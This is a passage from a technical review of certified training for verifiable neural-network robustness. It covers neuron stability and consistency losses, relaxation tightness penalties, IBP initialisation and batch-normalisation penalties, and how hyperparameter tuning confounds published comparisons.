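Stability terms based on l and u apply to one value of ε, and computing the bounds adds to the training time. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) avoids bounds. It compares each neuron's value z on the original image with its value on an attacked image, and counts the neuron as consistent if both values have the same sign.

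This count has no useful gradient either, so they replace it with the cosine similarity between the two lists of values in each hidden layer. The loss is

cross-entropy − β · (Σᵢ cosᵢ/γᵢ − KL),

where KL measures how far the attack changes the output probabilities. The factor γᵢ is 2 for the smallest hidden layer, 4 for the next smallest, and so on, so small layers count most. A ten-step attack looks for the image in the box that makes the expression in brackets as low as possible.

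The penalty on a neuron depends on the rest of its layer. Suppose the layer has one other neuron, whose value is always 1, and the original image puts the neuron being penalised at the midpoint of its range. If that range is [−1, 1], the attack can change the layer's values from (0, 1) to (−1, 1), which gives a cosine of 0.71. If it is [−0.1, 1], the worst change is from (0.45, 1) to (−0.1, 1), which gives a cosine of 0.87. The penalty is therefore larger for the range [−1, 1], as with the other terms.

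But cosine similarity is only a rough measure of stability. If two neurons' values change from (1, 0.1) to (0.1, 1), the cosine is 0.20, although neither neuron changes sign. The attack can also fail to find an input that would change a neuron's sign, so the term can miss unstable neurons, whereas IBP labels too many neurons unstable.

Liu and colleagues made their fairest comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They fine-tuned an ordinarily trained network with each method, choosing settings that gave similar accuracies. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 180 seconds for each of 200 images. TRADES is an adversarial training method that also penalises changes in the output probabilities but has no hidden-layer term. The last column gives the average time for images that the verifier either proved robust or timed out on.

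| Network | Training | Classified correctly | Stable neurons | Proved robust | Time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | TRADES | 69.8% | 53.0% | 38.5% | 67.3 |
| Small | Stability loss | 69.3% | 60.9% | 44.5% | 44.4 |
| Small | Consistency | 69.0% | 77.6% | 46.0% | 37.8 |
| Medium | TRADES | 74.7% | 46.9% | 35.0% | 85.3 |
| Medium | Stability loss | 74.4% | 49.4% | 41.5% | 77.1 |
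| Medium | Consistency | 74.0% | 56.8% | 45.5% | 55.0 |
| Large | TRADES | 77.6% | 27.7% | 5.5% | 165.9 |
| Large | Stability loss | 78.0% | 21.9% | 2.5% | 176.8 |
| Large | Consistency | 77.0% | 80.1% | 25.6% | 126.2 |

On the small and medium networks, both hidden-layer terms led to more proofs than TRADES and lowered accuracy by less than one point. This is better evidence that such terms help than the earlier comparisons. However, the two terms differ by only three images on the small network, and each result comes from a single training run. On the large network, only the consistency term helped much.

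Liu and colleagues also added the consistency term to other training methods, and the results depended on how well the verifier already performed without it. On a large digit network trained at ε = 0.3 and checked at 0.2, adding the term to ordinary adversarial training raised the share of images proved robust from 0.2 to 83.4 per cent and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. On the small CIFAR-10 network, trained at 8/255 and checked at 2/255, adding it to the same training stabilised more neurons but lowered accuracy by 14.2 points and the share proved robust from 49.0 to 41.5 per cent.

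Neurons can also be stabilised by changing their biases. According to Liu and colleagues, *Training for Verification* (Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, 2024) does this during training and also prunes some inactive or unstable neurons. Increasing the bias by 0.1 makes a neuron with the interval [−0.1, 1] always active, while a neuron with [−1, 1] needs a change of 1 in either direction to become stable.

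### Whether fewer unstable neurons make a network less expressive

Stabilising neurons restricts the network on a single input region. If every neuron is stable there, the network is linear on that region. For a neuron whose pre-activation z lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u, making it always active replaces max(0, z) with z and changes its output by up to |l|, while making it always inactive changes its output by up to u. With bounds of [−0.1, 1], the better choice changes the output by at most 0.1, but with [−1, 1] either choice can change it by up to 1.

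But each image has its own region, so a neuron can be stable in every region and still be active for some images and inactive for others. The network can therefore remain highly non-linear across the dataset. The restriction becomes serious when many images lie close to the point where a neuron switches, which is more likely when ε is large. This fits Xiao and colleagues' results, in which the stability loss reduced accuracy more as ε increased on both datasets.

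Liu and colleagues varied the weight β of the consistency term on the small CIFAR-10 network and checked 50 images each time.

| β | Classified correctly | Stable neurons | Proved robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 76.0% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 72.2% | 42.1% | 22% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 60.9% | 34% |
| 6 | 67.1% | 71.8% | 32% |
| 9 | 66.0% | 74.3% | 32% |

Raising β above 3 stabilised more neurons and lowered accuracy further, but the verifier did not prove any additional images robust. Some of the drop in accuracy relative to β = 0 comes from training for robustness rather than from stabilising neurons, because setting β to 0 also removes the attack from the loss.

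The share of stable neurons does not reliably predict what a verifier can prove. On a small digit network at ε = 0.2, TRADES left 34.8 per cent of neurons stable, and ordinary adversarial training left 65.7 per cent. α,β-CROWN nevertheless proved more images robust for the TRADES network, 89.5 per cent against 86.7 per cent, though the adversarially trained network was also less robust under attack. On the large digit network at ε = 0.3, the consistency term kept 52.5 per cent of neurons stable, but about 23,000 of the roughly 48,000 hidden neurons were still unstable, and the verifier proved no images robust within its time limit.

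Training for stability also produces a different network, so a proof about that network doesn't apply to the original. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) raises this objection and instead proposes looking for stable neurons in each subproblem while verifying the original network.

### Separate terms and combined losses

SABR and MTL-IBP put IBP bounds into the classification loss, so their gradients already push hidden bounds towards values that improve the output bound. In *CTBENCH*, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.4 points higher than IBP-R's at 2/255 and 7.5 points higher at 8/255. MTL-IBP also classified more images correctly at both radii.

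Good certified accuracy is therefore possible without a separate area or stability term. The networks, tuning and verifiers differed, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding such a term to MTL-IBP would help. A direct test would be to add the term to MTL-IBP, retune both weights, and compare accuracy and verification time on the same architecture.

Liu and colleagues compared their consistency term with SABR, but only on 50 images per dataset. On digits at ε = 0.1, the verifier proved all the images robust for their network and only 22 per cent for SABR's. SABR did far better at that radius in *CTBENCH*, so this SABR network was probably badly tuned. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier proved 54 per cent of images robust with consistency training and 50 per cent with SABR, a difference of two images. In that test, 87.6 per cent of neurons were stable in the SABR network and 79.6 per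 cent in the consistency-trained one, although SABR has no separate term for stability.

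## Training terms that make the verified loss itself tighter

The penalties in the previous section prepare a network for a complete verifier that runs after training. Training on a verified loss needs a bound at every step, so the bound must be fast to compute. If it is also loose, training adjusts the weights to prevent outputs that no input can produce. An explicit tightness term can reduce these unnecessary adjustments by rewarding networks whose true minimum is close to the fast bound.

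### When a relaxation gives the exact answer

*Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) introduces two such terms for Fast-Lin. Fast-Lin encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, and the lower line passes through the origin.

Let L be the output bound, and let x̂ be the input at which the relaxed problem reaches it. Running the real network on x̂ gives f(x̂), and

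L ≤ true minimum of f ≤ f(x̂).

If f(x̂) = L, the bound is exact. Backsubstitution already provides x̂, so this check takes only one ordinary pass through the network.

The same idea gives a condition on each neuron. Let z′ be a neuron's value when the real network runs on x̂. The upper line meets the graph of the ReLU only at z = l and z = u, and the lower line meets it only at z = 0. The bound is therefore exact if

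- z′ equals l or u at every unstable neuron where backsubstitution used the upper line, and
- z′ equals 0 at every unstable neuron where it used the lower line.

This can happen even when some neurons are unstable. Zhu and colleagues give the example f = x2 − |x1|, where the network computes |x1| as ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1). Their input is (0.1, 0.42) with ε = 0.2, so x1 lies in [−0.1, 0.3] and x2 in [0.22, 0.62]. Both ReLUs for |x1| are unstable, with upper lines 0.75·x1 + 0.075 and −0.25·x1 + 0.075. Subtracting both from x2 gives

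f ≥ x2 − 0.5·x1 − 0.15.

The minimum is −0.08, at x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.22. The real network also outputs −0.08 there, because x1 is at its upper limit and −x1 is at its lower limit. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a looser bound of −0.18. The exact bound is negative, so the property is false and x̂ is a counterexample. A tighter bound makes the verifier's answer more accurate without making the network robust.

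The condition fails in the running example. The relaxed problem reaches its upper bound of 3 on z3 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0. At that point, both z values are 1 instead of −2 or 2, and the real z3 is 2.

The condition also limits how loose the hidden bounds can be. If a real input gives a neuron the value u, then the upper limit u is that neuron's true maximum. The lower limit l can still be loose without affecting the output bound, because the upper line passes through (u, u) for every l.

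### Penalties on the output and on the hidden neurons

Zhu and colleagues turn the two checks into penalties. The output penalty is

d = f(x̂) − L,

which is never smaller than the gap between L and the true minimum. The neuron penalty r is the average, over all unstable neurons, of

- |z′| where backsubstitution used the lower line
- min(|z′ − l|, |z′ − u|) where it used the upper line.

For the property f = 3.5 − z3 in the running example, L = 0.5 and f(x̂) = 1.5, so d = 1. Both first-layer neurons are 1 away from their upper limit, so r is also 1.

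The training loss is the verified loss plus two penalties, λΣd and γΣr, where each sum has one term for each wrong label. Unlike the ReLU stability loss, neither penalty requires a neuron to become stable.

Zhu and colleagues argue that r guides training better than d because d compares only the outputs. A small d does not guarantee that the relaxed solution's hidden values are close to any the real network could produce. For example, Fast-Lin's lower line allows a negative ReLU output. Reducing r brings the two solutions together at every unstable neuron.

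If a neuron's outgoing weight is 0.01, its error contributes little to d but counts fully in r. Unlike d, r also depends on how the network is scaled, as do the penalties in the previous section. The neuron penalty is also stricter than necessary for CROWN. When CROWN uses a lower line with slope 0, the line matches the ReLU for every z ≤ 0, but r still pulls z′ towards 0.

### Certified errors with and without the penalties

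Zhu and colleagues added the penalties to an earlier method that trains on Fast-Lin's output bound. Setting λ and γ to 0 recovers the earlier method, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the penalties better than most comparisons in this field.

The table shows the results in per cent. Certified error is 100 minus certified accuracy, and attack error is the share of images that the network misclassifies under a 100-step attack. Computing all the hidden bounds takes a lot of memory, so the runs marked "estimated" approximate them with 50 random projections.

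| Data, ε | Network | Certified error, without | With | Attack error, without | With |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 0.1 | 2 × 100 | 14.85 | 13.32 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Digits, 0.1 | Small | 4.47 | 3.65 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Digits, 0.1 | Small, estimated | 4.47 | 4.32 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 2 × 100 | 61.39 | 56.05 | 49.4 | 44.3 |
| Digits, 0.3 | Small | 31.25 | 29.65 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
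| Digits, 0.3 | Small, estimated | 42.70 | 41.36 | 26.0 | 24.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small, estimated | 53.19 | 51.52 | 48.0 | 47.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large, estimated | 45.78 | 45.19 | 38.5 | 38.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small, estimated | 75.45 | 74.70 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large, estimated | 74.04 | 73.74 | 68.8 | 68.5 |

Certified error fell in all ten comparisons, but tighter bounds explain only part of this. Loose bounds can account for at most the gap between certified error and attack error. This gap shrank in eight comparisons, stayed the same in one and grew in one. On the 2 × 100 network at ε = 0.1, the attack error did not change, so the whole improvement in certified error came from a smaller gap. At ε = 0.3, the certified error on the same architecture fell by 5.3 points and the attack error by 5.1, so nearly all of the improvement came from the network's greater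 resistance to attack.

The penalties use l and u, so noise in the estimated hidden bounds should make them less effective. On the small digit network at ε = 0.1, the penalties reduced certified error by 18 per cent with fully computed bounds and by 3 per cent with estimated ones. At ε = 0.3, the reductions were 5 and 3 per cent. The comparison at ε = 0.1 is doubtful because the two baselines have the same certified error and the same ordinary error but different attack errors, which may be a copying mistake.

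On the 2 × 100 networks, the penalties reduced certified error by 10.3 per cent at ε = 0.1 and 8.7 per cent at ε = 0.3. Zhu and colleagues compare this with the reductions of 5.9 and 10.0 per cent that Salman and colleagues achieved by solving a linear program for every hidden bound. The penalties slow training, but verifying the trained network requires only the fast verifier.

### Whether the neuron penalty really works better

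Zhu and colleagues also trained the small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 with one penalty at a time, trying 12 weights for d and 10 for r. The lowest certified error was 52.48 per cent with d alone and 52.27 per cent with r alone, compared with 53.19 per cent for the baseline.

This difference of 0.2 points is too small to show that r is better, because results varied by much more than that between runs. Three successive weights for r gave 52.56, 53.38 and 52.60 per cent. The difference is clearer at large weights. With a weight of 1, d raised certified error to 59.23 per cent, while r gave its best result. But the two penalties have different units, so equal weights don't mean equal strength. Using both penalties gave 51.52 per cent, better than all 22 single-penalty runs, but this was also a single run.

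The best evidence for r comes from repeated runs with CROWN-IBP on digits at ε = 0.3. Zhu and colleagues trained ten small architectures five times each, with and without r. Average certified error was lower with r on nine of the ten, and the mean over all ten fell from 11.53 to 11.17 per cent. The improvement on most architectures was smaller than the variation between runs, but a lower average on nine of ten would be unlikely by chance.

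On eight larger architectures, r lowered the best certified error from 7.99 to 7.26 per cent, but the median rose slightly, from 8.38 to 8.44 per cent. Reporting only the best network would therefore have overstated the benefit.

These experiments used r only in the first stage of training, and the second stage used IBP alone. Any improvement in the final network must therefore come from a better starting point for the second stage.

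### How IBP bounds grow before training

The start of training matters even more when the loss uses only IBP. The original method needed hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data) in which ε slowly increased, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to shorten this phase by changing the initial weights, adding batch normalisation to every layer, and introducing two penalties.

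A short calculation shows why the initial weights matter. Suppose a layer has n inputs, each with an interval of half-width r, and its weights are random with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. IBP adds up the absolute values of the weights, so the half-width after the layer is about

n · σ√(2/π) · r

for Gaussian weights. The ReLU then halves the width on average, because an interval is as likely to lie on the negative side of zero as on the positive side. The layer and its ReLU together multiply the half-width by nσ/√(2π).

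A standard choice for ReLU networks is σ = √(2/n), which keeps the neurons' values at about the same size from layer to layer. The intervals, however, widen by a factor of √(n/π) per layer. For n = 500 this factor is 12.6, so four layers widen the intervals about 25,000 times.

Shi and colleagues chose the initial weights so that the factor is 1, which requires σ = √(2π)/n. For n = 500, this reduces σ from 0.063 to 0.005. The intervals no longer grow, but the values shrink by a factor of 12.6 per layer. The bounds are narrower but no tighter relative to the true ranges, because rescaling the weights does not change propagation tightness.

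This initialisation can still affect comparisons of bound widths. In some experiments, *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) uses it even for adversarially trained networks, so that their IBP bounds can be compared fairly with those of IBP-trained networks.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation subtracts each neuron's average over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Mao and colleagues say the best practice for IBP training is to compute the average and standard deviation from the unperturbed images and use the same values for the bounds.

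Verified training tends to make neurons inactive, so Shi and colleagues use batch normalisation to help balance active and inactive neurons. Batch normalisation subtracts each neuron's average value. This puts some of the neuron's values on each side of zero, so it is less likely to be inactive for every image.

When every hidden layer has batch normalisation, initialising with smaller weights should leave the normalised hidden bounds almost unchanged at the start of training. If a layer's weights are 12.6 times smaller, the standard deviation of its values and the width of its intervals both shrink by that factor, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. Smaller weights can still help, because the output layer has no normalisation and a gradient step of a given size changes small weights proportionally more.

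Implementation details can also affect the results. Mao and colleagues found two recurring errors in earlier code while preparing *CTBENCH*. Programs that split a batch into parts to save memory normalised each part separately. Some programs also changed the means and standard deviations used for normalisation between running the attack and computing the loss, so the two steps used slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues fixed both errors by setting these statistics once per batch.

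### Penalties on growth and on imbalance

The growth penalty of Shi and colleagues acts directly on the hidden bounds. Let Δ₀ be the average width of the input intervals and Δᵢ the average width of the hidden bounds in layer i. The penalty for that layer is

max(0, c − Δ₀/Δᵢ)/c,

averaged over the layers, where c is a tolerance. With c = 0.5, a layer incurs no penalty until its intervals are more than twice as wide as the input's. At 10 times the input's width the penalty is 0.8, and at 1,000 times it is 0.998.

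The penalty is therefore almost flat when the bounds are very wide. With widths measured in units of the input's width Δ₀, its derivative with respect to Δᵢ is 0.02 at Δᵢ = 10 and 0.000002 at Δᵢ = 1,000. The penalty works best on layers whose bounds are already moderately narrow, so it depends on the rest of the training method to narrow them that far.

The formula measures only width, so training could reduce the penalty in a network without batch normalisation by shrinking the weights. Batch normalisation mostly prevents this, although training can still shrink its learned scale. A lower penalty is therefore better evidence of tighter bounds in a network with batch normalisation.

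Training could also reduce the growth penalty by making neurons inactive, because narrower ReLU outputs lead to narrower intervals in the next layer. The balance penalty counteracts this by increasing when either the always-active or the always-inactive neurons dominate the mean and variance of a layer's values. Without it, a layer could have very tight bounds but pass on almost no information about the image.

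Both penalties apply only while ε is increasing, so the last part of training has no explicit tightness term, as with r in CROWN-IBP. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* uses them for IBP and a related method, Exp-IBP, with a weight of 0.5 for the first 81 epochs on CIFAR-10, and describes this as common practice.

### How much of the gain belongs to the penalties

Shi and colleagues trained for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on TinyImageNet, and did better than earlier methods that used hundreds or thousands. Mao and colleagues later retrained and retuned IBP with the same initialisation, normalisation and penalties. The table compares their results, in per cent, with the published ones.

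| Data, ε | Classified correctly, published | Retuned | Certified, published | Retuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 0.1 | 98.84 | 98.87 | 97.95 | 98.26 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 97.67 | 98.54 | 93.10 | 93.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84 | 67.49 | 52.85 | 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94 | 48.51 | 34.97 | 35.28 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.92 | 26.77 | 17.87 | 19.82 |

The retuned networks matched or exceeded the published certified accuracy in every case, so the full set of changes also works when other researchers apply it. The further improvements can't be credited to the penalties, because Mao and colleagues also tuned the ℓ1 regularisation, corrected the batch normalisation and used a complete verifier. All their IBP-based methods use the penalties, so comparing those methods doesn't show what the penalties add.

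To measure the effect of the penalties alone, one would train pairs of networks with the same initialisation, normalisation and schedule, setting the penalties' weight to 0 in one network of each pair. The growth and balance penalties would also need separate tests, because the balance penalty may help by keeping neurons active even if it does not tighten the bounds.

Kaulen and colleagues report that all the leading methods still used the penalties in 2026. They varied the penalty weight together with many other settings, so they did not test the effect of removing the penalties. For CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet, they got better results with a lower weight than earlier work used. They also found that plain IBP often did better with a longer initial phase than in earlier work. The changes by Shi and colleagues made short schedules workable, but a slow start can still improve the final network.

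## What tightness terms cost in tuning and in transfer between architectures

Every explicit tightness term adds a weight to tune. If the weight is too small, the term has no effect, and if it is too large, the network classifies worse. Finding a good value means training several networks and comparing them. The best weight also depends on the method's other settings, so adding a term can mean retuning those too.

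### Settings in training and in verification

Certified training already has many settings to tune. Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods over the ranges below. "Shi penalties" refers to the two penalties Shi and colleagues introduced, one on interval growth and one on imbalance between active and inactive neurons. The two penalties share one weight.

| Setting | Range | Methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
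| Weight of the Shi penalties | 0 to 1 | all |
| Weight of ℓ1 regularisation | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ | all |
| Warm-up (epochs on the ordinary loss alone) | 0 to 5 | all |
| Ramp-up (epochs during which ε grows) | 10 epochs to 75% of training | all |
| Training radius | 1 to 2 times the test radius | all |
| Optimiser, learning rate and its decay | five settings | all |
| Weight of the ordinary loss, at the start and end of ramp-up | 0 to 1 | IBP, CROWN-IBP |
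| Final share of CROWN-IBP bounds in the verified loss | 0 to 1 | CROWN-IBP |
| Size of the small box, or weight of the IBP loss | 0.001 to 0.5 | SABR, MTL-IBP |
| Steps, step size and radius of the attack | three settings | SABR, MTL-IBP |

Interval bound propagation (IBP) has 12 settings to tune, CROWN-IBP has 13, and SABR and MTL-IBP have 14 each. Trying every combination of three values for each of IBP's 12 settings would take 531,441 training runs.

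Some of these settings have overlapping effects. Kaulen and colleagues multiply the Shi penalties by λ(1 − ε/ε_train), where λ is the weight and ε_train is the full training radius, so the penalties fade out as ε grows. If ε grew linearly, λ = 0.5 with 80 ramp-up epochs would apply the same total penalty as λ = 0.25 with 160. Someone who lengthens the ramp-up without changing λ therefore also increases the total penalty, and can't tell whether the longer ramp-up or the larger penalty helped.

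A verifier that optimises slopes has its own settings: the number of gradient steps, their size, whether to optimise the hidden bounds too, and for which layers or neurons. The step size can matter a great deal, as it did for SLiR, but a poor choice of these settings can only loosen the bounds. Trying another usually takes seconds or minutes, whereas correcting a poor choice in training requires training the network again.

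### Why a good weight changes with width and depth

The area penalties and the ReLU stability loss sum one term per hidden neuron, while the classification loss is one number per image. Doubling the network's width doubles the number of terms. It also widens the intervals, because each neuron sums twice as many inputs. With standard initial weights, a layer with n inputs multiplies the half-width of the IBP intervals by about √(n/π).

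To see the combined effect, suppose the inputs and the first hidden layer have intervals of half-width 0.1, and every hidden interval is centred on zero. IBP-R's penalty for the interval [−r, r] is r²/2. The last column gives Shi and colleagues' growth penalty with a tolerance of 0.5.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Sum of areas | Average area | Sum if intervals don't grow | Growth penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
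| 4 × 100 | 16,650 | 42 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 4 × 200 | 262,000 | 328 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 5 × 100 | 530,000 | 1,060 | 2.5 | 0.71 |

Doubling the width multiplies the sum by 16, and adding one layer multiplies it by 32. An untrained ten-class classifier has a classification loss of about 2.3. With a weight of 0.0001, the penalty adds 1.7 to the loss of the smallest network, 26 to that of the wider one and 53 to that of the deeper one. A weight that balances the two parts of the loss in the first network would therefore make the penalty much larger than the classification loss in the other two. The difference should shrink during training as the intervals narrow.

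Dividing the penalty by the number of neurons solves only a small part of the problem. The average area still rises about eightfold with width and 25-fold with depth, because most of it comes from the last hidden layer, where the intervals are widest. Initial weights that keep the intervals from growing remove this effect, and together with averaging they would give all three networks the same penalty at the start of training. But batch normalisation brings back much of the growth.

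The growth penalty barely changes in the table because it averages over layers and cannot exceed 1. But it is almost flat on wide intervals, so a similar penalty on two networks doesn't mean the same weight suits both.

Other normalisations have side effects too. Zhu and colleagues average their neuron penalty over the unstable neurons. If two neurons have penalties of 1 and 0.1, the average is 0.55, and stabilising the second neuron removes it from the average, which rises to 1. The layer weights of Liu and colleagues (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) sum to less than 1 at any depth, but adding a new smallest layer halves all the other weights.

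### Tuning with a grid

For *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues tried a fixed list of values for each setting and used their own judgement to shorten the search. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the lists contain seven ℓ1 weights, four weights for the robust loss, three training radii and three weights for the IBP loss, which gives 252 combinations. This is close to the maximum of 250 evaluations that Kaulen and colleagues attribute to this benchmark. Training one network took about 10 hours on one GPU, so the full grid would take about 2,500 GPU-hours before any verification.

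The grid did not include the weight of the Shi penalties, which was 0.5 on digits and CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on TinyImageNet for every method. Trying five weights instead of one would have raised the number of combinations from 252 to 1,260.

Mao and colleagues give separate figures for the new code and the new settings for one case, IBP on digits at ε = 0.3. The published certified accuracy was 93.10 per cent. The same settings gave 93.18 per cent in their code, and tuning raised this to 93.80 per cent. They warn that the two effects can't be fully separated, because their corrections to batch normalisation also made new settings possible.

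Some differences within the grid may be due to chance. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 55.45 per cent without ℓ1 regularisation and 55.99 per cent with the best weight. This difference of 0.54 percentage points is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.68 across three runs with different random seeds, which averaged 55.32 per cent.

### A joint search over all the settings

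Kaulen and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next configuration to try. They looked for a Pareto front, which is the set of configurations for which no other configuration does better on accuracy or certified accuracy without doing worse on the other. A network with 80 per cent accuracy and 63 per cent certified accuracy can be on the same front as one with 78 and 64 per cent, but one with 77 and 62 per cent can't join them because it is worse than both on both measures.

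For each method and benchmark, they did the following:

1. Train networks with 10 random configurations, then with 90 that the model suggests.
2. Measure certified accuracy with IBP, then try CROWN-IBP and CROWN on the images that remain.
3. Run the search with three random seeds, for 300 training runs in total, and merge the three fronts.
4. Run α,β-CROWN on the networks on the merged front, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. If the front has more than five configurations, test only one from each group with nearly identical results.

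All the networks in the main experiments were CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network that is standard in this field. Across the four methods and three benchmarks, the searches took about 7,500 hours and the final verification took about 7,200 hours, with one GPU per job.

A shorter time limit saves much of the verification time. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a limit of 100 seconds cut it from 1,311 to 208 hours and identified nearly the same front. Running fewer trials in each search is riskier, because the area under the front grew by 0.6 to 9 per cent between the 50th and the 100th trial, depending on the method and benchmark.

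The measure in step 2 takes little enough compute to make the search practical, but it doesn't always rank networks as α,β-CROWN does. Kaulen and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.76 between the two, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 1 for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and 0.39 for SABR on TinyImageNet. One of the other correlations of 1 comes from a front with only two networks. They could compute these figures only for networks on the fronts, which differ less from one another than the full set of trained networks does.

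The low correlations occur where complete verification certifies the most additional images. On the MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained at 2/255, CROWN-IBP certified 23.3 per cent of images and the complete verifier certified 64.4 per cent. On their IBP network, the figures were 54.6 and 56.0 per cent. Tuning with fast bounds will underestimate networks like the MTL-IBP one, and may therefore lead to stronger tightness penalties than a complete verifier needs.

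### How undertuned the published configurations were

The table compares the *CTBENCH* networks with configurations that Kaulen and colleagues picked from their fronts to match or beat those networks. All figures are percentages.

| Data, ε | Method | Classified correctly, grid | Joint search | Certified, grid | Joint search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 69.18 | 55.99 | 55.99 |
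| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 76.33 | 57.11 | 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86 | 80.15 | 63.61 | 64.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 79.87 | 64.41 | 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | 50.98 | 35.28 | 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 | 52.47 | 32.59 | 34.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 | 56.06 | 35.34 | 34.26 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 54.18 | 35.41 | 35.27 |
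| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 | 32.12 | 19.82 | 21.60 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 | 30.82 | 22.14 | 22.20 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58 | 42.10 | 20.96 | 27.42 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 39.75 | 27.73 | 30.67 |

Accuracy on unperturbed images improved in 11 of the 12 rows, often by several points. Certified accuracy improved less consistently, and several changes are smaller than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points. Part of the gain on unperturbed images comes from a different tuning goal, since Mao and colleagues prioritised certified accuracy. The two studies also used different complete verifiers.

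The largest changes alter comparisons between methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy fell from 7.3 to 3.6 points. On TinyImageNet, its lead over SABR fell from 6.8 to 3.3 points, although its lead over plain IBP grew.

The penalties of Zhu and colleagues reduced certified error on CIFAR-10 by 0.3 to 1.7 points. Gains of this size can easily come from tuning but be credited to an explicit tightness term. If someone tries 20 weights for a useless term, and runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best run will be about 0.9 points better than average by chance. The baseline needs the same number of attempts for a fair comparison.

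The joint search also limited SABR's box to half the training radius, although the best SABR network of Mao and colleagues at 8/255 used a ratio of 0.7. This may be why no SABR network on the new front matched the old certified accuracy at that radius. The highest certified accuracy among them was 34.96 per cent, with the ratio at its upper limit of 0.5 and the training radius equal to the test radius. A larger training radius would also have enlarged the box.

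### Which settings mattered, and whether the penalties stayed

Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in predicted performance each setting explains. The settings that divide the loss between accuracy and robustness mattered most: the weight of the ordinary loss for IBP and CROWN-IBP, the box size for SABR, and the weight of the IBP loss for MTL-IBP. The training radius and the attack settings were also often important. Kaulen and colleagues singled out the Shi penalties only for CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet.

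The grid of Mao and colleagues left out many of the good values for IBP. It allowed the ordinary loss a weight of at most 0.3. In eight of the nine IBP configurations that Kaulen and colleagues list, its weight at the end of ramp-up was higher than that, and on TinyImageNet it was at least 0.87. (These figures assume that the listed end values are fractions of the start values. Some are larger than the start values, which the search didn't allow for the weights themselves.)

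Of the 35 configurations listed across all methods, 33 give the Shi penalties a non-zero weight, between 0.06 and 0.90. The other two are the most accurate and least certified configurations on their fronts, one for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and one for IBP on TinyImageNet.

This is only weak evidence that the penalties help. The search could choose any weight from 0 to 1, so most configurations would have a non-zero weight even if the penalties did nothing. For other settings, though, the search often chose an endpoint of the range, such as a training radius equal to the test radius, so it could have chosen a weight of zero here if that had been clearly better.

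### Tuning a verifier

*Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tunes how CROWN chooses the lines around S-shaped activation functions. The method has two settings, which all neurons in a network share: a starting position for the point where a line touches the curve, and a factor that multiplies this position until the line is a valid bound.

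For a sigmoid neuron on the interval [−2, 2], a tangent is a valid upper line only if it touches the curve at about 0.92 or further right. Starting at 0.5 with a factor of 1.5, the method tries 0.5 and 0.75, then accepts 1.125. With a factor of 2, it accepts 1.0. CROWN's usual binary search would move the point close to 0.92, but a tangent further right may give a better output bound.

König and colleagues used an automatic configuration tool that tried 150 pairs of settings for each image and kept the pair with the best output bound. They tested 16 combinations of network and radius with 100 images each, and the number of images certified rose from 252 to 260 out of 1,600.

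König and colleagues report an average improvement of 25 per cent in the output bound, but almost half of that comes from one case, where the bound rose from −15.6 to −5.5. They count this as a 184 per cent improvement because they divide by the new value. Dividing by the old value gives 65 per cent for this case and about 15 per cent on average. Their method also computed 150 bounds per image where the baseline computed one, so the comparison doesn't show whether this is a good use of the extra time. For the sigmoid networks, CROWN also optimised slopes, but they left tuning that optimiser's learning rate to future work.

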